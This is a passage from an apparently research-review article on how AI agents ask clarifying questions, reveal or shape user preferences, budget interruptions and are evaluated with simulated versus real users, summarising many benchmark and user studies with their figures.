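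GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 36 percent, ahead of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6. It typically used all five turns and showed more examples. Its average rose to 46 percent when the researchers replaced its item descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue. An example therefore helps more when its description includes features that the shopper hasn't considered.

COSHOP probably exaggerates how often questions fail. The researchers derived each shopper's categories from purchase records instead of asking people. As a result, none of the 100 simulated readers can name a preferred author without an explanation, and none of the clothes shoppers can say whether they want something waterproof until they see an example. Most real shoppers could answer both questions immediately.

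### Facts that prompt a new preference

Sometimes a single fact is enough for a user to form a requirement. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, gives the example of a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates but decides to have them when the agent mentions a shoe that includes them. The simulated user reveals such a "triggered" preference only if the agent brings up that exact feature, and deflects general questions such as "Is anything else important to you?"

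The benchmark mixes triggered preferences with three other kinds. The strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied them to these degrees on average:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, but missing from the request | 80% | 88% |
| Flexible | 93% | 93% |
| Impossible to meet, so the user must accept a fallback | 82% | 61% |
| Triggered by a fact | 23% | 65% |

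It satisfied every preference in 26 percent of the shopping tasks and 21 percent of the travel tasks.

The higher travel score for triggered preferences doesn't show that the agent mentioned the right facts. Each travel booking has about 14 options, and only one meets all the user's preferences. An agent that finds this option through the other preferences also satisfies the triggered one, even if that preference never comes up.

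The shopping score has a different weakness, which is that some of the triggered preferences are obscure values from the product catalogue, such as exactly 19 servings in a pack of protein powder. Few real people would start to want that after hearing about it. An agent could score well by reciting every detail of every product, which would exhaust a real user.

*ACCORD* also tested an instruction that made agents state, before every action, whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. Sonnet 4.5's scores for triggered preferences barely changed. GPT-5.1's rose from 18 to 30 percent in shopping, where the tasks contain only about 35 such preferences, but did not rise in travel. The instruction directs the agent's attention to what the user already wants, but to uncover a triggered preference, the agent has to consider which facts might change the user's mind.

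### Requirements that change during the work

Two small studies looked at how interfaces can support people whose requirements are still forming. In one, *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), twelve people designed software for planning a trip and moving to a new city. All of them started with a basic goal and refined what they wanted after seeing a first result. "After I see something, I might have different ideas," one said.

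DuetUI therefore gives the user an interface built for the task and treats the user's changes as guidance. If a traveller edits the accommodation section to prefer bed and breakfasts, the agent fetches suitable listings and rearranges the page. In a second study, 24 people used DuetUI and Stitch, a Google tool that creates interfaces through chat. They went through 6.9 rounds of input and response per task with DuetUI, compared with 2.4 with Stitch, in about the same total time. They spent less time writing prompts with DuetUI, evidently because reacting to something on the screen was quicker than describing it. They also gave DuetUI a higher usability score (74 out of 100, against 64).

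*IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that keeps the requirements separate from the draft. The tool lists each requirement as an item that the user can edit or remove, offers sliders for qualities such as length, and links the requirements to the text they affect. Twelve people compared it with an ordinary chat interface. With the tool, they tried out requirements, checked the effect on the text and gradually settled on the ones to keep, and they reported less mental effort than with chat. The list makes it easy to drop a requirement, which DiscoverLLM's simulated user never does.

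Once an agent has built something, a new requirement means changing finished work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models handled such changes across 61 programming tasks. In one task, the user of a drawing program gets a menu for adding connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. Of the 147 groups of requirements that came after an initial request, 85 depended on information the agent could not have had earlier, so asking more questions at the start might not have revealed them.

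| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did better when the requirements arrived in stages, but this doesn't mean that late requirements are harmless. Staging also gave an agent a new session for each request, so it could concentrate on one part at a time, whereas an agent given all the requirements at the start had one session to finish the work.

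When a requirement introduced new information, the agents usually understood it, and they implemented it at the first attempt 77 percent of the time. They had more trouble keeping everything else working. About 11 percent of the requirements that had worked failed a later check, and when a stage failed, agents fully repaired it within two corrections only 15 percent of the time. This is a reason to show a rough version early, before there is much finished work to break. Some requirements will still come late, as they did in SWE-Clar's client conversations.

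### Whether a draft reveals a preference or creates one

DiscoverLLM, COSHOP and the coding benchmark all set the right result before the interaction starts. In the poem example, the tree already contains the tabby cat, so a poem about a whale can't make this user want a whale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of preferences, not their construction, and that real users may give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

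Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that in some tasks, drafts and alternatives help form what the user wants. A person may begin by caring equally about quality and cost, notice that the available options all cost about the same, and then give more weight to quality. Preferences can also depend on which options are shown. In the compromise effect, adding another option makes the one that is now in the middle more attractive. A manager who prefers a 2-page report to a 10-page one might choose 10 pages if the agent also shows a 30-page version. Even a perfect agent could not have discovered a preference formed this way beforehand, because the preference did not yet exist.

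Researchers could test whether drafts only reveal what people already want or also help create their preferences. They could randomly divide people with the same general goal into two groups and show each group a different first draft. If drafts only reveal existing preferences, both groups should end up with similar requirements on average. If drafts help create preferences, each group's requirements should lean towards the draft it saw.

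In DiscoverLLM's study with real people, Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This supports their assumption that people rarely abandon a requirement once they have it, but it doesn't settle whether the preferences came from the drafts. Someone whose preference came from the first draft would also have little reason to reverse it, especially in a session of about 15 minutes.

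GATE provides some evidence that asking people questions need not change what they want. Participants who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like those who had only written instructions. However, GATE compared the share of people who said yes to each case, so it would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. A short interview about email addresses may also influence people less than a polished draft would.

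If a user is happy with the result, the agent has produced something the user accepts. Saying that the agent "found" what the user wanted is a stronger claim, because it implies that the user would have wanted much the same thing after seeing other drafts. The difference hardly matters for a haiku, but it matters more for a report, because a manager could defend its structure to the board as their own decision when it came from the agent's first layout.

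Some requirements don't depend on how the manager reacts to a draft. If the tax adviser needs fiscal quarters, a table in calendar quarters is wrong even if the manager likes it. An agent should look up such facts and present them with the draft.

It would also help to record where each requirement came from. Ram and colleagues found in their review that systems rarely track which parts of a jointly developed request came from the user and which from the system, and almost never separate tentative preferences from firm ones. A note such as "calendar quarters: chosen in the first draft, not confirmed" would let the manager reconsider the choice later.

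### How a first draft can anchor the user

Evidence from writing assistants suggests that people often accept a draft's choices. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

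About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers' views seem 4.5 points more extreme and the writers seem 7.8 points more confident. When writers preferred the AI version, about half the time they said it expressed their opinion better, so the draft may have helped some of them put a view into words. Writers generally did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they approved drafts that did. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the drafts.

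In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the AI model's draft changed how readers saw a writer more when the model knew less about the writer's view. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating of how much the writer agreed with the proposal, and about 5 to 6 points when it received the writer's full paragraph. Users with few settled requirements leave more of a draft's choices to the agent and have less basis for rejecting those choices. Everyone in the experiment wrote their own paragraph first. People who begin with the AI's draft might be easier to influence, but the experiment didn't test that.

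In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions affect people who are still thinking. Their assistant, based on the old GPT-3 model, offered text whenever a writer paused and was designed to argue that social media was either good or bad for society. In 1,291 writing sessions, people who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to cover it, even after accounting for suggested text that they accepted directly. Interviews with 19 writers, conducted while replaying their sessions, showed that they had often started judging suggestions before finishing their own ideas, and then built on what the assistant proposed. They felt fully in control because they could edit everything. Most assistants are less one-sided, so their influence may be weaker, but any early draft can interrupt a user's thinking in the same way.

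An agent can reduce this risk by asking users to note what they already know before it shows them anything, and by keeping the first draft rough. *Inkspire* (2025), which describes a sketching tool for designers, cites earlier research in which polished images kept people attached to one idea more than rough sketches did. *Inkspire* therefore experiments with showing AI images in less detail. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether generative AI strengthens this attachment overall.

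Several drafts give the user a useful comparison only if they differ in ways that matter. Kim and colleagues found that when models offered several options, the options often lacked the variety users needed. Three layouts for the manager's report, all in calendar quarters, would give the manager no more reason to think of fiscal quarters than one layout would.

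## What questions cost users and how they change users' judgment

Answering a question can be a far greater burden on the user than the 3 minutes in the manager's example. It also changes how carefully people check the result.

### What makes a question burdensome

Answering a clarifying question may take only seconds. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, showed people a product, hid it, and had them find it again in a catalogue by answering questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". An answer took about 7 seconds on average. Although everyone had just read the product's description, about 10 percent of the answers were "not sure" and another 12 to 17 percent were wrong. An unsure answer took 10.8 seconds, compared with 6.6 for a correct one, so a question the user can't answer takes longer and gives the agent no information.

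Wrong answers also lead to more questions. When the system replaced people's mistakes with the correct answers, people answered 11 questions per product on average, and 14 percent said they stopped because they were tired of answering. In another group, where the system took answers as given, people answered 21 questions per product, and 34 percent said they stopped for that reason.

Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers interrupted on screen needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. Suppose the manager needs 12 minutes to get back into other work after a 3-minute question. Asking then saves an average of 3 minutes instead of 15, and it saves time on average only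 if the chance of error is above 25 percent, rather than above 5 percent.

The same question disrupts users less at a natural break in their work. In a five-day field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), an assistant approached programmers 229 times, for example after an ambiguous prompt or when they saved a finished set of changes. The programmers were more receptive once they had finished writing code and begun to review it.

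A question can also delay other work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, while another asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If old reports already show the time zone, the first agent's needless question takes up the user's time and delays the second agent.

Finally, the user has to read the question and work out what the agent needs. A message in accounting jargon about quarters, currencies and refunds takes more effort than "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" Even a short question wastes the manager's effort if they have already answered it.

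### Good and poor questions in web search

Before agents were common, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues studied how the quality of a search engine's clarifying questions affects users (*Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, 2023). Good questions helped people find relevant pages and left them more satisfied. Poor and mediocre questions did harm, so people might have been better off without them.

Zou, Sun and colleagues studied whole search sessions in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They gave 89 people tasks such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and showed some of them questions above the search results. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from, while a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

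| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Positive about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% |

Users were almost as satisfied with middling questions as with good ones, which conflicts with the 2023 result. Ratings varied widely between people and the groups were small, so the differences are uncertain. In both studies, users were less satisfied with poor questions than with none. But poor questions didn't visibly slow people down. People found about 1.7 relevant pages per minute with no questions, 1.9 with only poor ones and 2.0 with only good ones.

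The order of the questions also seemed to matter. Average satisfaction was 3.04 in sessions where a poor question came before a good one, and 3.28 where the good one came first. A good question can therefore only partly make up for an earlier poor one.

### Why the number of questions is a poor measure

Counting questions hides these differences in quality. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two customer-service agents that would count as equally demanding because each asks one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, while the other proposes a replacement item, which only the customer can approve.

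Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a user-attention cost for each message that asks for something:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the question is, from 0 to 10. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores both from the conversation up to the question, without the reply or the final result. A question has a high *v* only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't contain it and the agent can't look it up.

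With invented scores, three messages to the manager might compare like this:

| Message | Readability | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" | 19 | 9 | 1.15 |
| A long message in jargon about several necessary choices | 8 | 8 | 1.80 |
| "What were last quarter's sales?", when the figure is in the shared folder | 19 | 1 | 1.95 |

The scale is useful for comparing agents, but a message scored 2 doesn't necessarily take twice as long to answer as one scored 1.

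Because a model rates the messages, the researchers checked its ratings against people's. Two annotators compared 80 pairs of messages for readability and 80 for value. The model agreed with them 90 percent of the time on both measures, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Two other annotators compared 60 pairs of whole conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost to be more tiring 75 percent of the time. The value score alone predicted their judgments almost as well (74 percent), while question length predicted them little better than chance (57 percent). Needless questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones.

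This is decent evidence that the measure reflects something a count does not, but it comes from two people reading simulated conversations. People who have to answer the questions while working may experience them differently. The choice of model also matters, since Grok 4.6 agreed with the annotators about value only 77 percent of the time.

### Limiting agents to one, two or three questions

An interruption budget caps the number of messages in which an agent may ask the user for something optional. Exchanges that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count towards it. Once the agent has used up its budget, the system blocks further optional questions and tells the agent to proceed with the information it has.

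Zhang and colleagues tested such budgets with eight models on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom support and in online shopping. GPT-5.5 simulated customers who gave details only when asked. The table compares each budget with unlimited questions.

| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
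| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The share of the reward kept makes limits on questions look less harmful than they are, because agents earn much of the reward without asking anything. With unlimited questions, they scored 49.4 out of 100. Their score with no questions, inferred from the figures, would be about 35. Asking therefore adds about 14 points, and half of that gain is lost when agents are limited to one question.

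Questions beyond the third still helped, but they added only 1.8 points of reward per unit of user attention, about half the average. A limit of three therefore suits users who would give up about two points of reward to save one unit of attention, and a higher limit suits users who care more about the result. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they required by only 16 percent.

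Customers would notice a smaller saving than the table suggests, because each conversation also contains more than three compulsory exchanges on average. When the researchers counted each of these as one unit, the savings fell to 38, 27 and 17 percent. Agents could get around a limit on messages by putting more questions into each one, but the average rose only from 1.9 questions per message without a limit to 2.1 with a limit of one message.

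The best limit on questions depends on how well a model asks them. In telecom support with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

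### Checking questions against earlier answers

A limit doesn't determine which questions an agent should ask, so Zhang and colleagues had the model review each optional question in a separate step before the user saw it. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. Its memory includes the user's earlier answers word for word.

Under the same limits, this review cut the attention cost by a further 13 percent and lowered the reward by less than one point. The review removed 20 percent of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5 percent of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, the reviewer removed good and bad questions alike. In one follow-up on telecom support, 49 of GPT-6 Astra's 59 redundant requests asked for a number the customer had already supplied.

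The reviewer also blocked questions it should have allowed. In the shopping tasks, it often mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. A list of available waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the shopper wants. When the reviewer had to justify each block with evidence, the reward in these tasks rose by 5 points for the three models tested.

Asking too little was the larger problem in these shopping tasks. Each shopper held back about seven requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. So an agent that takes up little of a user's attention may be asking well or may be leaving out questions it needs to ask.

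### How people check an answer after questions

A question takes up the user's attention only until they reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the reply. They had 180 people each use an assistant to make three everyday decisions, drawn from six scenarios about earbuds, a smart lock, a trip to New York, an apartment, a car and a group dinner. Half of the participants got an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions.

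Every scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In the smart lock scenario, for instance, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about participants' preferences for two of the three decisions.

Each participant received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. The wrong answers still matched any preferences the participant had stated. For example, one might recommend fitting the lock yourself, as the participant wanted, but mention a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The participant could spot the error by comparing the roughly 200-word answer with the list of requirements beside the chat.

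| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also felt less need to double-check the answer, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. Feeling understood may have discouraged them from checking, as a plausible plan can.

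Without questions, people accepted correct answers 61% of the time and wrong answers 39% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points. With questions, the rates were 76% and 52%, a gap of 24 points. The questions therefore made people more likely to accept any answer, but not noticeably worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Some of this readiness to accept answers is a benefit. Participants asked for changes to suit their own taste in 19 percent of cases without questions and 11 percent with them, which suggests that the questions had already settled many preferences. This explains part of the rise in accepted wrong answers, because participants with no complaint about taste had one less reason to reject an answer. Participants named the error in 38 percent of wrong answers without questions and 30 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

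The number of wrong answers users accept also depends on how many errors the questions prevent. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong when the assistant doesn't ask. At the rates in the experiment, users would accept about 8 of them. After questions, users accept 52 percent of wrong answers, so they would also accept about 8 if 15 answers were wrong. Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of the errors to keep the number of accepted errors the same.

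Good questions can do much better than that, as they did in SWE-Clar, but the experiment by Zheng and colleagues couldn't show this benefit because it fixed the share of wrong answers at two in three for everyone.

### Errors near the topic of a question

The questions affected participants' judgment most on the decisions they covered. When the assistant had asked questions, participants accepted 60 percent of the answers with an error in a decision it had asked about. They accepted 43 percent when the error was in the remaining decision, close to the 39 percent among people who got no questions. Participants also named the error less often when it was near a question's topic (23 percent, against 37 percent).

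The same could happen with the quarterly report. A manager who has just chosen fiscal quarters might check that the headings are fiscal and overlook that the table leaves out the last quarter.

People sometimes accepted errors they had noticed. After the experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said yes had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time, and those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90 percent of the time. Hindsight may have influenced these answers.

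The design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a personalised answer. The answer followed the participant's choice when the assistant asked about a decision, but the system picked one of the two options at random when it didn't ask. People may have checked less because the conversation made the matter feel settled, or because the answer visibly suited them. They may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the topic.

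People accepted more errors near a question's topic and felt less need to check the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues think that being asked and getting a personalised answer both contributed. Personalisation could explain the first effect, but it doesn't obviously explain the second.

An experiment could test this by asking people in the no-question group about their preferences afterwards. The random option would have matched about half of those preferences. If people accepted errors in these matching paragraphs as often as in the personalised ones, personalisation would probably explain the effect. If they accepted fewer errors, being asked would probably matter too. However, seeing the answer first might bias the preferences people report.

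### Do users need a strict limit?

Only 17 percent of participants in this experiment agreed that answering the questions was extra effort, and the average rating for usefulness was about 8 out of 10. In the product-search study with corrected answers, about half the people said they would be willing to answer 6 to 10 questions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

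These results may weaken the case for strict limits less than they seem to, because people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues answered unusually good questions. The researchers generated three candidates for each decision, rated them and kept the best. Each question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback. The participants were also in a paid study, so the questions didn't interrupt other work.

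Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had to write their own questions, and even under a limit, about a fifth of the questions had a value of 4 or less. A strict limit makes sense for such an agent because it can't reliably tell which of its questions are worth asking. The same limit would hold back an agent that asks good questions, especially when a shopper has seven unstated requirements. Requests for permission to take risky actions shouldn't count toward the limit, since an agent that has used up its questions should still need approval before emailing the board.

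### Helping users keep checking

Better questions won't stop users from checking answers less, because the questions in the experiment were already good. The agent could put each of the user's fixed requirements next to the fact that determines whether it is met, such as "Install within one week. The bracket arrives in two weeks." A plain list of requirements beside the answer is probably not enough, since participants had the requirements beside the chat and still accepted about half of the wrong answers after the agent asked questions.

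*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool that lets users write requirements in ordinary language and mark each one as a hard rule or a flexible preference. The tool translates the hard rules into formal logic and uses a program to check the plan against them, while a language model judges whether it meets the preferences. Users then see which requirements the plan meets or violates.

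In their studies, the two types of requirement improved the tool's performance, its perceived usefulness and users' satisfaction. But the experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that higher satisfaction isn't evidence of better checking. The tool also relies on a language model to translate the rules, so a mistranslated rule could make a bad plan look safe.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant check its own answer more carefully on the topics it has asked about, where users are most likely to miss an error. This adds no work for the user. They also warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", which could make users even less likely to check it.

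An agent can also make the user stop and compare the answer with an important requirement before accepting it, but this adds a burden of its own. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), every chatbot that deliberately made people do more work raised mental demand, effort and frustration compared with ChatGPT. Some participants said the extra effort improved their thinking, while others said it got in the way of the task. As with requests for approval, an agent should save these prompts for cases where an error would be serious.

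## Evidence from real users and deployed agents

Most of what researchers know about agents' questions comes from experiments with simulated users, because hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive. But the results apply to real users only if the simulated ones behave like them, so researchers have begun to run the same tasks with both groups. Logs from deployed agents provide a separate check because they record what agents ask during ordinary work.

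### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user usually has a complete set of preferences before the conversation starts. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a study of travel planning, a hidden profile determines the user's opinion of every itinerary, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only puts that opinion into words. The simulated traveller answers at once and never forgets or changes a preference. In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues have another model check the client's replies before the agent sees them.

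Real users often leave questions unanswered. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), twelve people used PITCH, an agent that starts conversations about their daily plans. Ten of them did not fully answer its questions, and 109 of the 336 conversations ended with PITCH's last message unanswered. People may answer more carefully when an agent needs the reply to finish their work, but a manager in a meeting could easily miss a question about whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters.

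Researchers can build some of this behaviour into a simulation. The "impatient" user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) can stop answering at any point, and answers about two-thirds of the questions on average if the assistant asks as many as it can. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, their value-of-information assistant, with a user who gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly" a fifth of the time, and their main findings still held. Both groups chose these rates instead of measuring them, so their tests show that a method can tolerate some inattention, but not how well it would handle the amount real users show.

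### The same customer-service tasks with people and simulators

Two groups of researchers used real people in place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

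The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving it more information sooner. A simulated customer might begin with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. When the customer volunteers these details, the agent doesn't have to notice that they are missing. The stricter simulated users in HiL-Bench and AppWorld-UL avoid this problem, but they may withhold more than people would.

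More capable models were not reliably more realistic at playing customers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to imitate the habits they had found in people, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older GPT-4o agent on 18 of the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never solved in five attempts with a simulated user to tasks it always solved. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50 percent by design, close to the 45 percent the agent achieved with American participants.

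The averages are similar, but at a given level of difficulty, the two rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. With American participants, the agent solved 31 percent of the tasks it had failed in all five simulator runs, but only 39 percent of those it had solved in three of the five. Some of this difference is chance, because an agent that can solve a task one time in five still has a 33 percent (0.8⁵) chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks were therefore probably counted among the hardest because of bad luck.

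The results also differed between two groups of users, so a single simulated success rate can't describe both. The agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39 percent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

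Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40 percent of those with simulators. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would probably focus too much on how agents carry out instructions and too little on how they handle unclear or incomplete ones.

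In both studies, however, participants acted out written instructions that described what the customer wanted. They could overlook a line, but they had no preferences of their own left to decide. So although the participants were real people, the results provide little evidence about a manager who has never thought about which quarters to use.

### Asking for facts that change the plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared people and simulators on planning problems, such as routes for drivers and shifts for nurses, in *From Questions to Decisions*. In Ask2Decide, their set of 43 tasks from November 2026, an operator knows facts that are missing from both the request and the records. Only some of these facts change the best plan, though the others sound just as important.

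In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Only the deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan.

A program calculates how much each fact matters. It gives every plan a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that is impossible to carry out. The regret of not knowing a fact *h* is

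Δ(*h*) = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* if *h* is false, loss of *x* if *h* is true}

The formula takes the worse of the two outcomes for each plan, then picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is 0 and asking about *h* can't improve the decision. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't require estimating how likely the fact is, so it can be calculated exactly, but it gives a rare problem the same weight as a common one.

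The value of one answer can depend on the others. In the calculation, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353 when the agent knows only the records, but falls to 0.007 once it knows the other hidden facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. A method that looks only one question ahead could therefore dismiss the ride limit at the start.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, for instance by saying only that the plan was wrong, compared with 7 percent for a simulated operator with an ordinary prompt. An agent that has learned to expect a full correction could therefore do badly with people.

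The agent's first plan was unworkable less often with people (33 percent of sessions) than with the simulator (48.5 percent). After revisions, the figures were 7.6 percent with people and 6.1 percent with the simulator. With so few sessions, both differences could be due to chance.

The participants were not professional planners, so the researchers gave them written notes, an automatic check of each plan and optional hints. The researchers also told participants to answer only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle. This rule may have led some people to hold back corrections, although the simulator had the same rule. A real dispatcher might answer general questions and correct the agent more freely, but might also forget facts that these participants had in front of them.

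Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulator, which left out the correcting fact 48 percent of the time. They then tested four models with it on all 43 tasks. The agents knew that their first plan would count, so they had a reason to ask before submitting it. Even so, 58 to 98 percent of the first plans were unworkable, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the agents had all the facts from the start.

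For the three models that asked regularly, the table shows how many of the hidden facts the operator had revealed before the first plan. There are 17 large tasks.

| Model | Facts that mattered, all tasks | Similar facts that didn't, all tasks | Facts that mattered, large tasks | Similar facts that didn't, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
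| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |

Across all tasks, the agents were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that mattered than facts that didn't, and on the large tasks they were no more likely to. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per large task, so it asked plenty of questions there but chose them poorly. The agents also had software for solving planning problems. Before asking about a deadline, they could have used it to test whether an earlier deadline would change the route.

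Ask2Decide also shows that a final result can hide poor questioning. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked less than one question per task on average, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.98. The loss later fell to 0.62, mainly because the operator found mistakes in the plans and rejected them up to twice.

### Whether a realistic simulator gives the right results

Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. In a test for *SWE-Together* (2026), four people saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one 46 percent of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

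Simulated users that write convincing messages can still produce inaccurate test results. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the three sets of checks designed to assess simulators detected the bias.

Training a simulator on real conversations might make it behave more like a person. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators trained this way substantially lower assistants' scores, and cites this as evidence that ordinary simulators are too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues tested one of them, UserLM-8B, and also found that agents did worse with it than with people. But they attribute this to its difficulty following complex instructions; for example, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service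 agent. A simulator can therefore lower scores without behaving more like a person.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. This approach would cost much less than replacing every simulated user with a person.

### Clarification in logged chats

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of simulation because the users have their own goals. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, in which people talk to OpenAI models. The models clarified something in 2 percent of their turns, compared with 6 percent for users. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In 45 percent of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably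 asked for.

Shaikh and colleagues also studied MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. These human assistants clarified in 2 percent of their turns, the same rate as the models, so that figure alone doesn't prove that the models asked too little. But the human assistants asked far more follow-up questions than the models. The distinction between clarifying and follow-up questions is uncertain, since the researchers often disagreed about it at first and GPT-4o-mini labelled most of the data.

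The tasks in the three collections also differ. An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), made a closer comparison by giving models the same conversations that people had continued. The models' replies were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain the questions and acknowledgements that establish shared understanding. Both studies mainly cover older chat models, so they can't show how often current agents ask questions.

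### When Claude Code stops and when users interrupt

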